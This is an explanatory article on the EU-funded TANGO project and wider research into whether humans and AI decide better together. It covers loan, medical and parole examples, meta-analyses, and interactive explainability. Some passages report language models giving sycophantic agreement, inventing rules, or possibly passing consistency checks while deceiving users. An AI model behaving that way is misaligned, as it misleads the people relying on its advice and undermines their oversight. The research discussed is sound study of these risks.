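# The TANGO project's research on joint human–AI decision making

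## What TANGO is and what it claims

TANGO is a European research project on how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make decisions together. Its full title is "It takes two to tango: a synergistic approach to human-machine decision making". The European Union funds it through Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and the work runs from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027. FBK's *TANGO*, the project page of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a partner research institute, gives the EU contribution as €7,008,798.75. Announcements from 2023, including BCAM's *TANGO project receives 8 M€ from the European Union* (2023), from the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics, and a notice from EIT Digital, the partner that coordinates the project's trials, put it at €8 million. Neither of these two gives a breakdown, but two British universities, Swansea and Warwick, take part without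 signing the EU grant agreement, and separate funding for them may explain the difference. An unrelated EU project on data sharing, now finished, is also called TANGO; the one described here has grant number 101120763.

Andrea Passerini, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, coordinates the work. The consortium started with 21 partner organisations from nine countries, according to BCAM's *TANGO projects starts with its first meeting*. Most are universities and research institutes, but the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Heidelberg University Hospital and Serbia's Ministry of Family Welfare and Demography would use the resulting systems themselves. The project includes AI researchers and specialists in cognitive and behavioural science, ethics and law, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's catalogue entry, *TANGO*.

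The project's central claim is about hybrid decision making, in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the same decision. According to the summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the two should share values and goals, each should know what it does better than the other, and together they should reach the best possible decision. Passerini, in the EIT Digital notice, called "a deep mutual understanding between humans and machines" essential to effective AI. Shared goals and knowledge of each other's strengths are the conditions that should lead to a better decision. An experiment can test for that result by comparing the decisions the person and AI make together with those each makes alone.

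CORDIS explains the need for the project by describing the adoption of AI support in high-stakes decisions as minimal, "chiefly due to the difficulty of assessing their assumptions, limitations and intentions". A doctor, for example, may not know which patients a system learned from, which patients it fails on, or whether its makers designed it to help patients or to save the hospital money. This explanation dates from the project's launch and isn't supported by a survey. Cost, legal liability and a poor fit with working routines could also keep AI out of hospitals and courts, and better understanding of the systems would not remove those obstacles.

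### Classifiers, confidence and two kinds of mistake

Much of the research deals with classifiers, programs that sort cases into fixed categories. Developers train a classifier on past cases whose outcomes they know. A bank might use ten years of loan records that list each borrower's income, debts and employment, and whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The program then uses those numbers to assess new applicants, but its answer depends only on the inputs it receives. A loan officer who has just heard that an applicant's employer is closing therefore has relevant information that the classifier lacks.

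Most classifiers also give a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the answer is to be correct. A confidence of 0.9 helps the officer only if about nine in ten answers with that confidence are correct, and on unusual cases the actual proportion can be far from that.

An explanation gives the person reasons for the output. One common form ranks the inputs by how much each affected the output. Another, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have led to a different output. For example, the classifier would have recommended the loan if the applicant had owed €5,000 less. Both forms describe how the classifier behaves, so an explanation can be accurate even when the classifier is wrong about the applicant.

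Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a classifier gives the right yes-or-no recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 20 errors, all through over-reliance. A colleague who overrules ten wrong recommendations and ten right ones also makes 20 errors, because she corrects ten and adds ten. To do better than the classifier, she has to overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones, so she needs some sign of which recommendations are wrong.

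The project points to the lack of such a sign, which can have two effects. People who cannot judge a system may refuse to use it, which is the problem the project's summary describes, or they may accept whatever it recommends. More trust would fix the refusal but make the uncritical acceptance worse.

### Deciding together and signing off

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the way developers, suppliers and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest that an AI decision system is safe because a person takes part somewhere. By that standard, even the officer who accepts everything the system recommends counts as a safeguard. The title plays on "greenwashing". TANGO funds the first author, Ben Wilson of Swansea University.

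The phrase "in the loop" once had a definite sense in engineering. In a remotely operated robot, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and an operator can monitor or reprogram the whole circuit. A system that recommends loans or treatments has no comparable circuit, because its information comes from many places and the decision does not routinely flow back to them. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, usually with no expectation that they will act. Wilson and colleagues argue that the label blurs the two senses, so the public takes it to mean that a person is in control when that person may only be receiving information.

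Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires effective human oversight, but Wilson and colleagues think the legal meaning of that requirement is still unclear. They also see no sign that the Act was founded on the idea of assurance, meaning grounds for believing that the oversight works. Under other rules, a company could avoid obligations by adding a person who signs off on decisions, even if that person never changes one. The EU's data protection regulation ties certain rights to decisions that rest "solely on automated processing", and a proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues also cite the scholar Ben Green, who found no empirical support for the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively and warned that oversight policies let public agencies escape blame for flawed algorithms.

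*Humanwashing* presents no new data, but it outlines planned surveys and fieldwork on how often people override the systems they are supposed to check. It establishes that the label is uninformative, but not how often the person behind it does nothing. It also proposes more useful questions about any such system: who takes part, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. An officer who receives a finished score and a button marked "approve" does badly on all but the first. An officer who can record her own view, ask what the score is based on, and add what she knows about the closing factory can at least decide jointly with the system, though only measurement can show whether she decides better.

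### Three strands of research

TANGO's first strand is a cognitive theory of mutual understanding, the state in which the person can anticipate and question the AI's judgments and the AI can take account of what the person knows and needs. The theory also covers how quick intuitive decisions differ from slower deliberate ones, and how that difference affects people's trust in human and AI teammates. CORDIS's *It takes two to tango*, the official report on the project's first 18 months, mentions a draft built around interactive explainability (making a system understandable through dialogue, without inspecting its internal workings). It also mentions early studies in which people tended to trust AI decisions more when those decisions seemed deliberate. That tendency would help the loan officer only if decisions that seem deliberate are also more often right.

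The second strand develops explanations that fit each user. The system should work out what a decision maker does and does not need to know to make an informed decision. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while the loan officer wants to know whether the classifier has missed something. A single explanation is unlikely to serve both, and detail that helps an expert may overwhelm a layperson.

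In the third strand, people and models learn from each other. A person corrects the model, and the model's explanations affect how the person decides. Project researchers also study learning to defer, which means training a model to decide some cases itself and pass the others to a person. The project calls this strand "human-in-the-loop" co-evolution. Wilson and colleagues criticize that term but make an exception for this case, because corrections that feed back into a model do form a loop. They also warn that such systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings, and that a loop built for learning does not provide oversight. Both warnings are relevant to TANGO, which intends to try its methods in medicine and banking.

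By March 2025 the project had first versions of its algorithms, according to the CORDIS report. Some are neuro-symbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. The partners had also settled the architecture of a shared software platform and were working on privacy and fairness.

### The four trials

TANGO plans to evaluate all this in pregnancy and postpartum care, credit lending, public policy and surgery. The official report covering the period to March 2025 describes only preparation for these trials: common guidelines for the trial handbooks, work on methods and data collection, and case studies still being designed. CORDIS's *It takes two to tango* lists dozens of publications on fairness, explanation and language models, but no title in the list reports a trial result. The latest entries date from 2025, so newer work could be missing.

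The pregnancy trial is the least clear from the public record. It is meant to support women during pregnancy and after birth, but the descriptions don't specify which decisions it covers. The project plans to produce a personal assistant for health and wellbeing, which suggests the trial is meant more to advise the women themselves than to give midwives or doctors a tool.

In credit lending, the decision is whether a bank should grant a loan. TANGO aims to support both loan officers and applicants, which strains the idea of shared goals somewhat. The bank wants repayment and the applicant wants the money, so a system that serves one of them well may disappoint the other. Both can benefit from recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. CORDIS lists a 2024 conference paper on recourse by researchers from the project, with "an Initial Exploration" in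 its title.

The policy trial concerns how governments design incentives and allocate funds. Serbia's family ministry is to formulate policies with the TANGO framework. According to *It takes two to tango*, the project page of the Serbian rights organisation A 11 Initiative, the citizens most affected will have a role from the design of the system to its evaluation. FBK is developing algorithms for social targeting (choosing who receives support) that draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Over-reliance and algorithm aversion are harder to measure here than in bank lending. A bank can count its mistakes because loans eventually turn out good or bad, but people disagree about what a fair allocation of family benefits is.

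Surgery has produced the most work so far. The surgical trial is meant to help teams make decisions during an operation, although CORDIS appears to list the Heidelberg partner's participation as ended. Three 2026 papers by researchers in Trento and Tromsø study surgical teamwork. Two acknowledge TANGO funding, but neither is presented as the trial. All three use recordings of clinical staff performing robot-assisted knee replacements on an artificial patient.

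The earliest paper, *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs* (De Luca, Longa and colleagues, 2026), presents a classifier that predicts from three minutes of recording whether an operation is slow, medium or fast. It cuts the recording into 15-second windows and represents each team member in each window as a point in a network. Links run from whoever is speaking to everyone else in the room, and from each person to the same person in the next window. The classifier scored 70.1% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The best rival design scored 67.3%, and the best method that used neither time nor interaction scored 61.8%. However, the data include only 14 complete operations, of which ten were medium, two slow and two fast, so the classifier could learn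 about slow surgery from only two operations.

De Luca and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour that would make the model predict a faster operation. Changing 10% of the team's behaviour, as the model categorises it from the sound of people's voices, raised predicted performance by about 50%. This improvement was only in the model's predictions, and no actual operation became faster. They also noticed that operations often slowed down when a surgeon with a democratic style talked to colleagues not involved in the current step, and that autocratic leaders tended to be quicker. An assistant designed to increase speed might therefore advise surgeons to talk less, which could be dangerous. *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (De Luca, Longa and Passerini, 2026) cites research in which excessive dominance discourages staff from speaking up and harms safety-critical communication.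 In the earlier paper, De Luca and colleagues acknowledge that operating time only approximates team performance and that experts still need to validate the suggestions.

A change to one person's behaviour is also unrealistic if everyone else carries on as before. De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026), in *From Multimodal Observation to Interpretable Suggestions*, therefore search the recordings for a team whose operation began similarly but had a better outcome. Their program then suggests the most influential behaviour that this team showed and the current team lacks, so each suggestion comes from something people actually did.

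Even with a recording, it is hard to say what a surgical team should have done differently. For *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics*, three annotators independently reviewed each six-minute clip, rated the teamwork, identified the moment that had harmed it most, and described how the team could have behaved instead. Two thirds of these judgments received a confidence of only 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. That uncertainty carries over to any program trained on them. Because all three papers use recordings, they also cannot show how a surgical team would respond to such a program's suggestions during an operation.

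## When a human and an AI together decide better than either alone

The better decisions that TANGO aims for would amount to synergy, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. The comparison has to include the AI's performance alone, because a team can do better than the person and still do worse than the AI. Augmentation is a weaker result, in which the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy is possible when there is complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI have different strengths or make different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

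TANGO researchers aim for synergy, which Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) define in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* as "combined performance that exceeds what either party achieves alone". In *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025) use a similar standard, complementary team performance, which requires that "team accuracy is higher than either the human or the AI working alone". They acknowledge that human–AI teams can outperform people but often fail to outperform the AI. Neither paper reports an experiment.

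### A hundred loan applications

Suppose a loan officer and a classifier judge the same 100 applications independently. The officer gets 80 right and the classifier 85.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 70 | 10 |
| Officer wrong | 15 | 5 |

If the two work together and get 83 right, that is augmentation without synergy, while 88 would be synergy. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick would get 95 right, missing only the five cases that both got wrong.

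Augmentation is easy here because it requires no judgment. An officer would rise from 80 to 85 by accepting every recommendation, or average 82.5 by tossing a coin at each disagreement. Synergy is harder, because she has to overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones. She reaches 88 if she corrects eight and wrongly overrules five, but only 83 if she corrects six and wrongly overrules eight. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is more accurate than the human and the team keeps every answer the two agree on.

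The solo scores alone don't show whether synergy is possible. Suppose the officer still gets 80 right and the classifier 85, but the classifier's 85 include all of her 80. Then choosing between their answers can never get more than 85 right.

Discussion might still produce an answer that neither had at first. A loan officer and an AI might both favour a loan until the officer asks what the AI's score is based on, finds that it assumes a steady salary, and remembers that the applicant's employer is closing. Campagner and colleagues include data on something similar, from a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions, first alone and then with an AI tool's answer. The doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong in 1,371 judgments, but the doctor's final answer was right in 245 of these. In another 173 judgments, the doctor abandoned a right answer that the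 AI had also given. The doctors only saw the AI's output and could not question it, so many of these changes may have come from a second look at the clip.

### What experiments have found

Most of the evidence on synergy comes from outside TANGO. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that studies using different measures can be compared. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

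That average covers two opposite patterns. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection produced both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

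The type of task mattered too. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but that effect was not reliably above zero (g = 0.19). At least one of TANGO's trials, on granting loans, involves a choice among fixed options.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and used AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so individual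 entries may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches the earlier one even though the two sets of studies barely overlap. Synergy was higher where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain that.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical study consisted of one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Synergy tended to be higher in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

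The difference between having feedback and not having it was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with clearly negative synergy without feedback (g = −0.31) and with a positive estimate with it (g = 0.30), but the positive estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the collection varied feedback alone, so this is a correlation. Berger and colleagues, who were funded by a different EU project, call for experiments that isolate the effect of feedback.

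If they are right, explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. That would be a problem for the loan officer, who may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

### Pooling answers without a conversation

The best demonstration of complementarity comes from another study outside TANGO, in which the physicians and the AI never interacted. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform. The researchers gave the same cases to five large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

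A program then merged the lists. It translated every diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. Suppose a physician lists a lung clot first and pneumonia second, while an equally weighted model lists pneumonia first and the clot third. Pneumonia ranks higher, with 1.5 points to the clot's 1.33.

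Combining one physician with one model gave more accurate diagnoses than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The combination helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models resembled one another more than they resembled physicians, especially in their wrong answers. A physician and a model therefore tended to give different wrong diagnoses, while the correct diagnosis gained support from both when their answers were combined.

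This supports TANGO's claim that people and AI have different strengths, but not its claim about mutual understanding, because the physicians and models never saw each other's answers. A fixed scoring rule combined them, and a project that aims to get people and AI to talk should have to show that talking works better than such a rule. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics. The study's five models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

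People and AI models may make similar errors in other fields too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, in tests on forecasting questions, current models' errors did not naturally differ enough from people's for collaboration to help. Prompts designed to make the errors differ more had little effect.

### The synergy gap and the six design elements

Turchi and colleagues, whose work TANGO funds, use the term "synergy gap" for the difference between what human–AI teams could achieve and what studies find they do achieve. The officer and classifier score 83 together but would score 95 with perfect choosing, so their gap is 12 points. Experiments rarely report that maximum. The meta-analyses compare teams with the better solo performer, so the full gap is at least as large as their figures suggest.

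Turchi and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on clearer explanations, better-calibrated trust and better interfaces, and neglected many other factors that affect the result. They drew up six design elements from a series of workshops. The six apply to the loan decision as follows.

The sociotechnical context covers what the bank counts as a good decision, who has a say in it, and how much time they have. Decision-making frameworks are the designers' assumptions about how people decide. A designer who expects the officer to weigh probabilities might show her a default risk of 12%, while one who expects her to draw on experience might show her similar past loans. The human decision participants bring their own expertise, fatigue and tolerance of risk. The officer's skill may also fade if she relies on the system for years.

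Questions about the AI's capabilities include whether the classifier can flag an applicant unlike any in its training data, and whether it predicts the outcome the bank cares about. Interaction covers whether the system recommends or only criticises, whether the officer or the system gives an assessment first, and how much the officer's information overlaps with the classifier's. Holistic evaluation considers more than accuracy, such as whether the officer keeps her independence and whether anyone can later trace who contributed what.

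Turchi and colleagues do not rank the elements of this checklist, estimate how much each one matters, or identify a combination that should fail, so no experimental result could count against the checklist as a whole. They say their design advice is not a set of prescriptive rules. But some of their individual suggestions are testable. They suggest that a slightly less accurate AI could lead to better decisions if people understood it better. A bank could test this by giving some officers the more accurate classifier and similar officers the easier one to understand, then comparing their decisions. Turchi and colleagues also suggest that synergy can develop as users gain experience with a system, which a study could test by following users over several months.

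### Does a stronger AI leave people anything to add?

As an AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for a person to correct. Suppose the classifier now gets 95 of the 100 applications right and the officer, working alone, gets two of the other five right. If the officer always chose correctly between the two answers, they would get 97 right together, but wrongly overruling two good recommendations would cancel the gain. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a perfect AI leaves no room for synergy.

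Recent medical evidence fits this worry. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of cases for doctors without AI, 57.5% for doctors with AI, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. An earlier trial that Bentegeac and colleagues cite found the same ordering, with 75% for doctors using conventional resources, 82% and 85% for two ways of working with AI, and 90% for the AI alone.

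The doctors in the kidney trial lost most of their potential gain by rejecting good advice. In 178 responses, GPT-5 was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, but the doctor switched to a correct diagnosis in only 85 of them. Over-reliance was rare, as one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The written cases came with carefully selected information, so the trial does not show that GPT-5 would do better than doctors on a ward.

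Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven clinical studies they examined, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that clinicians overrode the AI often, but in the wrong cases. In the study of bleeding in the gut, clinicians kept their first answer 1,059 times when the AI disagreed, and were right in only 410 of those cases. The other three studies without synergy show the same pattern.

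*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) puts the objection in mathematical form. In its model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from using the advice badly. The paper concentrates on the mistake of treating the advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts the person has already considered. An officer who marks an applicant down for low income, and then again because the classifier recommends rejection, may have counted the same income twice. If the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually decides better than the person and the AI together in this model, however little their information overlaps.

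Amin and colleagues also reply that people can postpone that point by learning to use advice better. Complementarity is also possible when skill differs widely, since the physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study improved the results of models that were more accurate than they were. The bank has the strongest reason to keep the officer when she knows something the classifier doesn't, such as the employer's closure. But the bank could also enter that fact into the system, and then she would lose her advantage unless she interpreted it better than the classifier did. So the objection does not rule out synergy, but it means a result obtained with one model may not hold for the next.

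### Is accuracy too narrow a measure?

Ferrario and colleagues, who are also outside TANGO, raise a different objection, that beating both solo scores is not enough to show that a way of working is good. An officer who is right 40% of the time and a classifier that is right 45% of the time achieve synergy if together they are right 50% of the time, but that is still too inaccurate for granting loans. A team can also improve on average while doing worse for one group of applicants. Nobody can make the comparison when a decision is due, because it requires knowing the correct answers.

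They would keep synergy as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable process when they follow a fixed procedure. Other evidence would include tests on different groups, trained users, and monitoring after each software update. The process's record could then give a rejected applicant reason to accept the decision, even though no one can yet verify it in her own case. On this view synergy is not sufficient, and it is not necessary either, because a person who always followed a perfect AI would decide reliably without doing better than the AI alone.

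Cost matters as well. Ferrario and colleagues subtract it from the gain:

net gain = reduction in errors − λ × cost

The reduction is relative to the better solo performer, and λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose the classifier alone makes 15 errors per 100 applications and the team makes 12, but the officer spends five extra minutes on each application, or 500 minutes in total. A bank that wants at least one error avoided per 100 minutes would need five fewer errors, so a reduction of three is not worth the time. If it accepts one per 200 minutes, it needs only 2.5 fewer errors, and the collaboration is worthwhile. Researchers can measure the errors and minutes in experiments, but the bank has to choose λ, and the applicants might choose a different value.

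## How people and machines can understand each other

To help the loan officer spot wrong recommendations, TANGO proposes building mutual understanding, mainly through interactive explainability, which means learning about a system by questioning it. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick and a member of the project, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics at Oxford, make the case for this approach in an article for Warwick Business School. CORDIS lists no publication whose title matches that of the project's draft paper on the theory.

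### The case for asking questions

Chater and Myers begin with the problem that neural networks are hard to read directly. A network's behaviour depends on billions of interacting numbers, so no single part contains, for example, the rule for refusing a loan. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to map the network's computations, has produced insights, but they think it may be impractical on its own.

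Human brains are no easier to read. Each has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and nobody can look inside a brain, even their own, to find out why a person made a decision. Yet people predict each other's behaviour and work together well enough to sustain complex societies.

Psychologists have found that people often confabulate when they explain their own thinking, meaning that they make up a plausible reason afterwards without intending to mislead anyone. Chater and Myers conclude that explanations still work between people because listeners test them. Listeners ask what would have happened in other circumstances, challenge weak reasons and notice contradictions over time. People could test an AI system in the same way.

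Suppose a system recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. The loan officer asks what it would recommend if the applicant had no debts. It would still recommend refusal, so something else must be enough to rule her out. The system then cites her eight months in her current job. The officer objects that yesterday it approved someone with similar finances who had been employed for only six, and it replies that the two work in different industries. The officer changes the industry on the application, runs it again and gets an approval. The officer now knows that the industry matters and can consider whether it is a good reason to refuse someone whose employer has just won a ten-year contract.

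The last step, changing the application and running it again, gave her better evidence than the others because it showed what the system actually did. When she asked what the system would recommend, she got another statement, which could be as unreliable as the first.

Checking a system's answer today against its answer yesterday is useful only if its explanations normally stay coherent over time. In *Explaining ourselves*, Dix (2025) lists coherence among several topics that he and others have worked on, mostly within TANGO. Some of that work has reached the prototype stage and some is still conceptual.

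### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Chater and Myers acknowledge that AI does not share the cognitive make-up, evolutionary history and experience of having a body that let people reasonably guess at each other's goals and beliefs. A language model's justification may sound like an account of its reasoning but have no reliable connection to the computation that produced its answer.

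They reply that human introspection may not be so different, because people confabulate too. This narrows the contrast but doesn't remove it. If a colleague tells a loan officer that she refused a loan because something felt wrong, the officer can guess what might have bothered her and what mistakes she tends to make, even if the stated reason is invented. The officer has much less basis for such guesses about an AI. The article offers no data on whether people or AI systems explain their own decisions more accurately.

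Chater and Myers also concede that coherence doesn't guarantee honesty or accuracy, because a sufficiently capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or could be trying to deceive its users. Safety researchers already try to provoke AI systems into forbidden behaviour before release, which is called red teaming. Chater and Myers propose that this probing continue for as long as people use a system. They also see a role for studying a model's internals, for safety, debugging and scientific understanding, but think that for practical trust it may matter more whether a system behaves coherently, responds to challenges and corrects itself.

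A bank would need more than a consistency check, because a classifier that consistently treats one group of applicants unfairly would pass. The comparison with human conversation also does not show that questioning a system leads to better decisions. A bank could test this by letting some officers question the system and giving others the same recommendations with a fixed explanation.

### Joint plans without communication

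People who work together also need to anticipate what each other will do. Chater and others have proposed that they often do this through "virtual bargaining", in which each person imagines what the two would agree on if they could negotiate, and acts on that. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, which was partly funded by TANGO.

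Pairs of strangers played 30 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, both players chose whether to press a button. In the simpler of two experiments, if only one pressed, that player gained 7 points and the other 3. If neither pressed, each gained 1, and if both pressed, each lost 1. A pair did best when exactly one player pressed, but each preferred to be that player. In some versions, each player had a colour and a dice roll showed a colour before every round, so the pair could use the dice to decide who should press.

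Many players seem to have used the colour of the dice to decide whether to press. In the first experiment, players pressed in 71.8% of rounds when the dice showed their own colour and 44.9% when it showed their partner's. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last.

A model in which players infer the most likely joint plan from their partner's past choices predicted 67.0% of decisions in the first experiment and 73.6% in the second. A model in which players repeat whatever has earned them points predicted 61.5% and 59.7%. But the evidence from the first experiment is mixed, because on a measure that penalises complicated models more heavily, the joint-plan model best fit 24 participants, the reward model 30 and a model of random pressing 26.

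A stable plan could also be unfair. In the second experiment, 29 pairs kept to a clear pattern for most of the game, and in 11 of those pairs one player always pressed while the other never did.

No AI took part in the study, and Le Pargneux and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory. An officer and an AI might reach a similar tacit arrangement, in which she checks unusual applications closely and accepts the AI's recommendation on routine ones. But virtual bargaining requires each side to guess what the other would agree to, which is easier between people because they have so much in common. The researchers suspect that coordination was harder because some players wondered whether their partner was a bot.

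### Trust in decisions that seem deliberate

An early TANGO experiment dealt more directly with AI. It found that people trust AI decisions more when the decisions seem deliberate, but only a one-sentence summary is public. CORDIS doesn't give the experiment's design, sample size or effect size, and no title in its publication list matches the experiment, so it is unclear whether participants saw a slow response, a written chain of reasoning or just a description of how the system worked.

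The closest published experiments concern trust in human reasoners. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, asked people to rate someone described as solving complex problems either by quick intuition or by long reflection. Some descriptions gave the person's past accuracy. In all 11 studies with human participants, people rated the deliberate reasoner higher, even when both were right 95% of the time. In the first study, the difference was between 0.53 and 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings, depending on what participants knew about accuracy. When participants in another study could win money by betting on who would solve a problem, 76.8% chose the accurate deliberate reasoner and 21.6% the equally accurate intuitive one. The preference persisted when people had only about six seconds to respond.

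De Neys and Raoelison warn that if people judge AI in the same way, a developer could increase trust by adding a delay or a long written argument without improving accuracy. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that the studies measured beliefs about good thinking, and that researchers still need to find out how the presentation of a model's reasoning affects trust.

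HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes an experiment by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which participants thought people and AI systems were more confident when they answered quickly. So a slow answer might seem more careful but also less certain.

### How a conversation can create errors

Interactive explainability relies on conversation, but Passerini and colleagues argue that conversation with a large language model can itself lead people into error. Suppose, for example, that the officer asks whether the bank may lend to someone on a temporary contract, and the model invents a rule against it. The invented rule is written as fluently as a real one, so she can't tell from the wording that it is false. To avoid over-reliance dependably, she would have to know the regulations already, and she may have asked because she doesn't. In that case, she is likely to accept the answer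 and refuse the loan.

Asking a model for an explanation may not help. Passerini and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people trust a model's responses more, even when those responses were deceptive.

Experts, by contrast, may be overconfident and dismiss a correct answer. A model could challenge them, but language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. A model that criticises too much may provoke algorithm aversion.

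A conversation can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose the officer suspects that an applicant is hiding debts and asks the model for signs of this in the file. It lists several large cash withdrawals but leaves out the steady savings, because she didn't ask about them. Now more suspicious, she assumes the debts exist when she asks her next question. The model describes the same withdrawals in different words, and she counts them as new evidence. If she then asks whether she is right, a sycophantic model will tend to agree. She ends up surer of her first guess without looking for anything that might disprove it. Psychologists call this tendency to seek and favour supporting evidence confirmation bias.

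Passerini and colleagues don't estimate how often either sequence happens. Chater and Myers treat self-correction under challenge as a reason for trust, but a sycophantic model may give way whether or not the challenge is justified. The officer could check for this by challenging a few answers she knows are correct, and she could ask for evidence both for and against her own view. Passerini and colleagues also discuss a proposal for "antagonistic AI" that confronts users with their assumptions, but nobody had tested it when they wrote.

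### Fairness explanations and parole decisions

An explanation can also warn people about a system's weaknesses. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested this in an experiment that TANGO partly funded, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). They recruited 48 non-experts in the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, and asked them to grant or deny parole in cases drawn from real US criminal records. The researchers copied each record across both races and sexes so that the groups had identical histories. Half of the candidates in each group had reoffended.

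Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness explanation, in varying order. The explanation was a chart of the AI's racial bias, defined as the difference between two groups in how often the AI was right when it recommended denying parole. The chart also showed how much each input contributed to the bias. To calculate an input's contribution for a real model, a program would shuffle that input's values among the candidates and measure the bias again. If shuffling prior crimes reduced the bias from 20 points to 5, prior crimes would account for 15 points.

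The experiment used no real model. The researchers set the recommendations to be right half the time for every group and generated the charts from random numbers. This prevented biased advice from affecting the results, but it also meant that neither the advice nor the charts could help anyone identify who would reoffend.

| Average result | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and fairness explanation |
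|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
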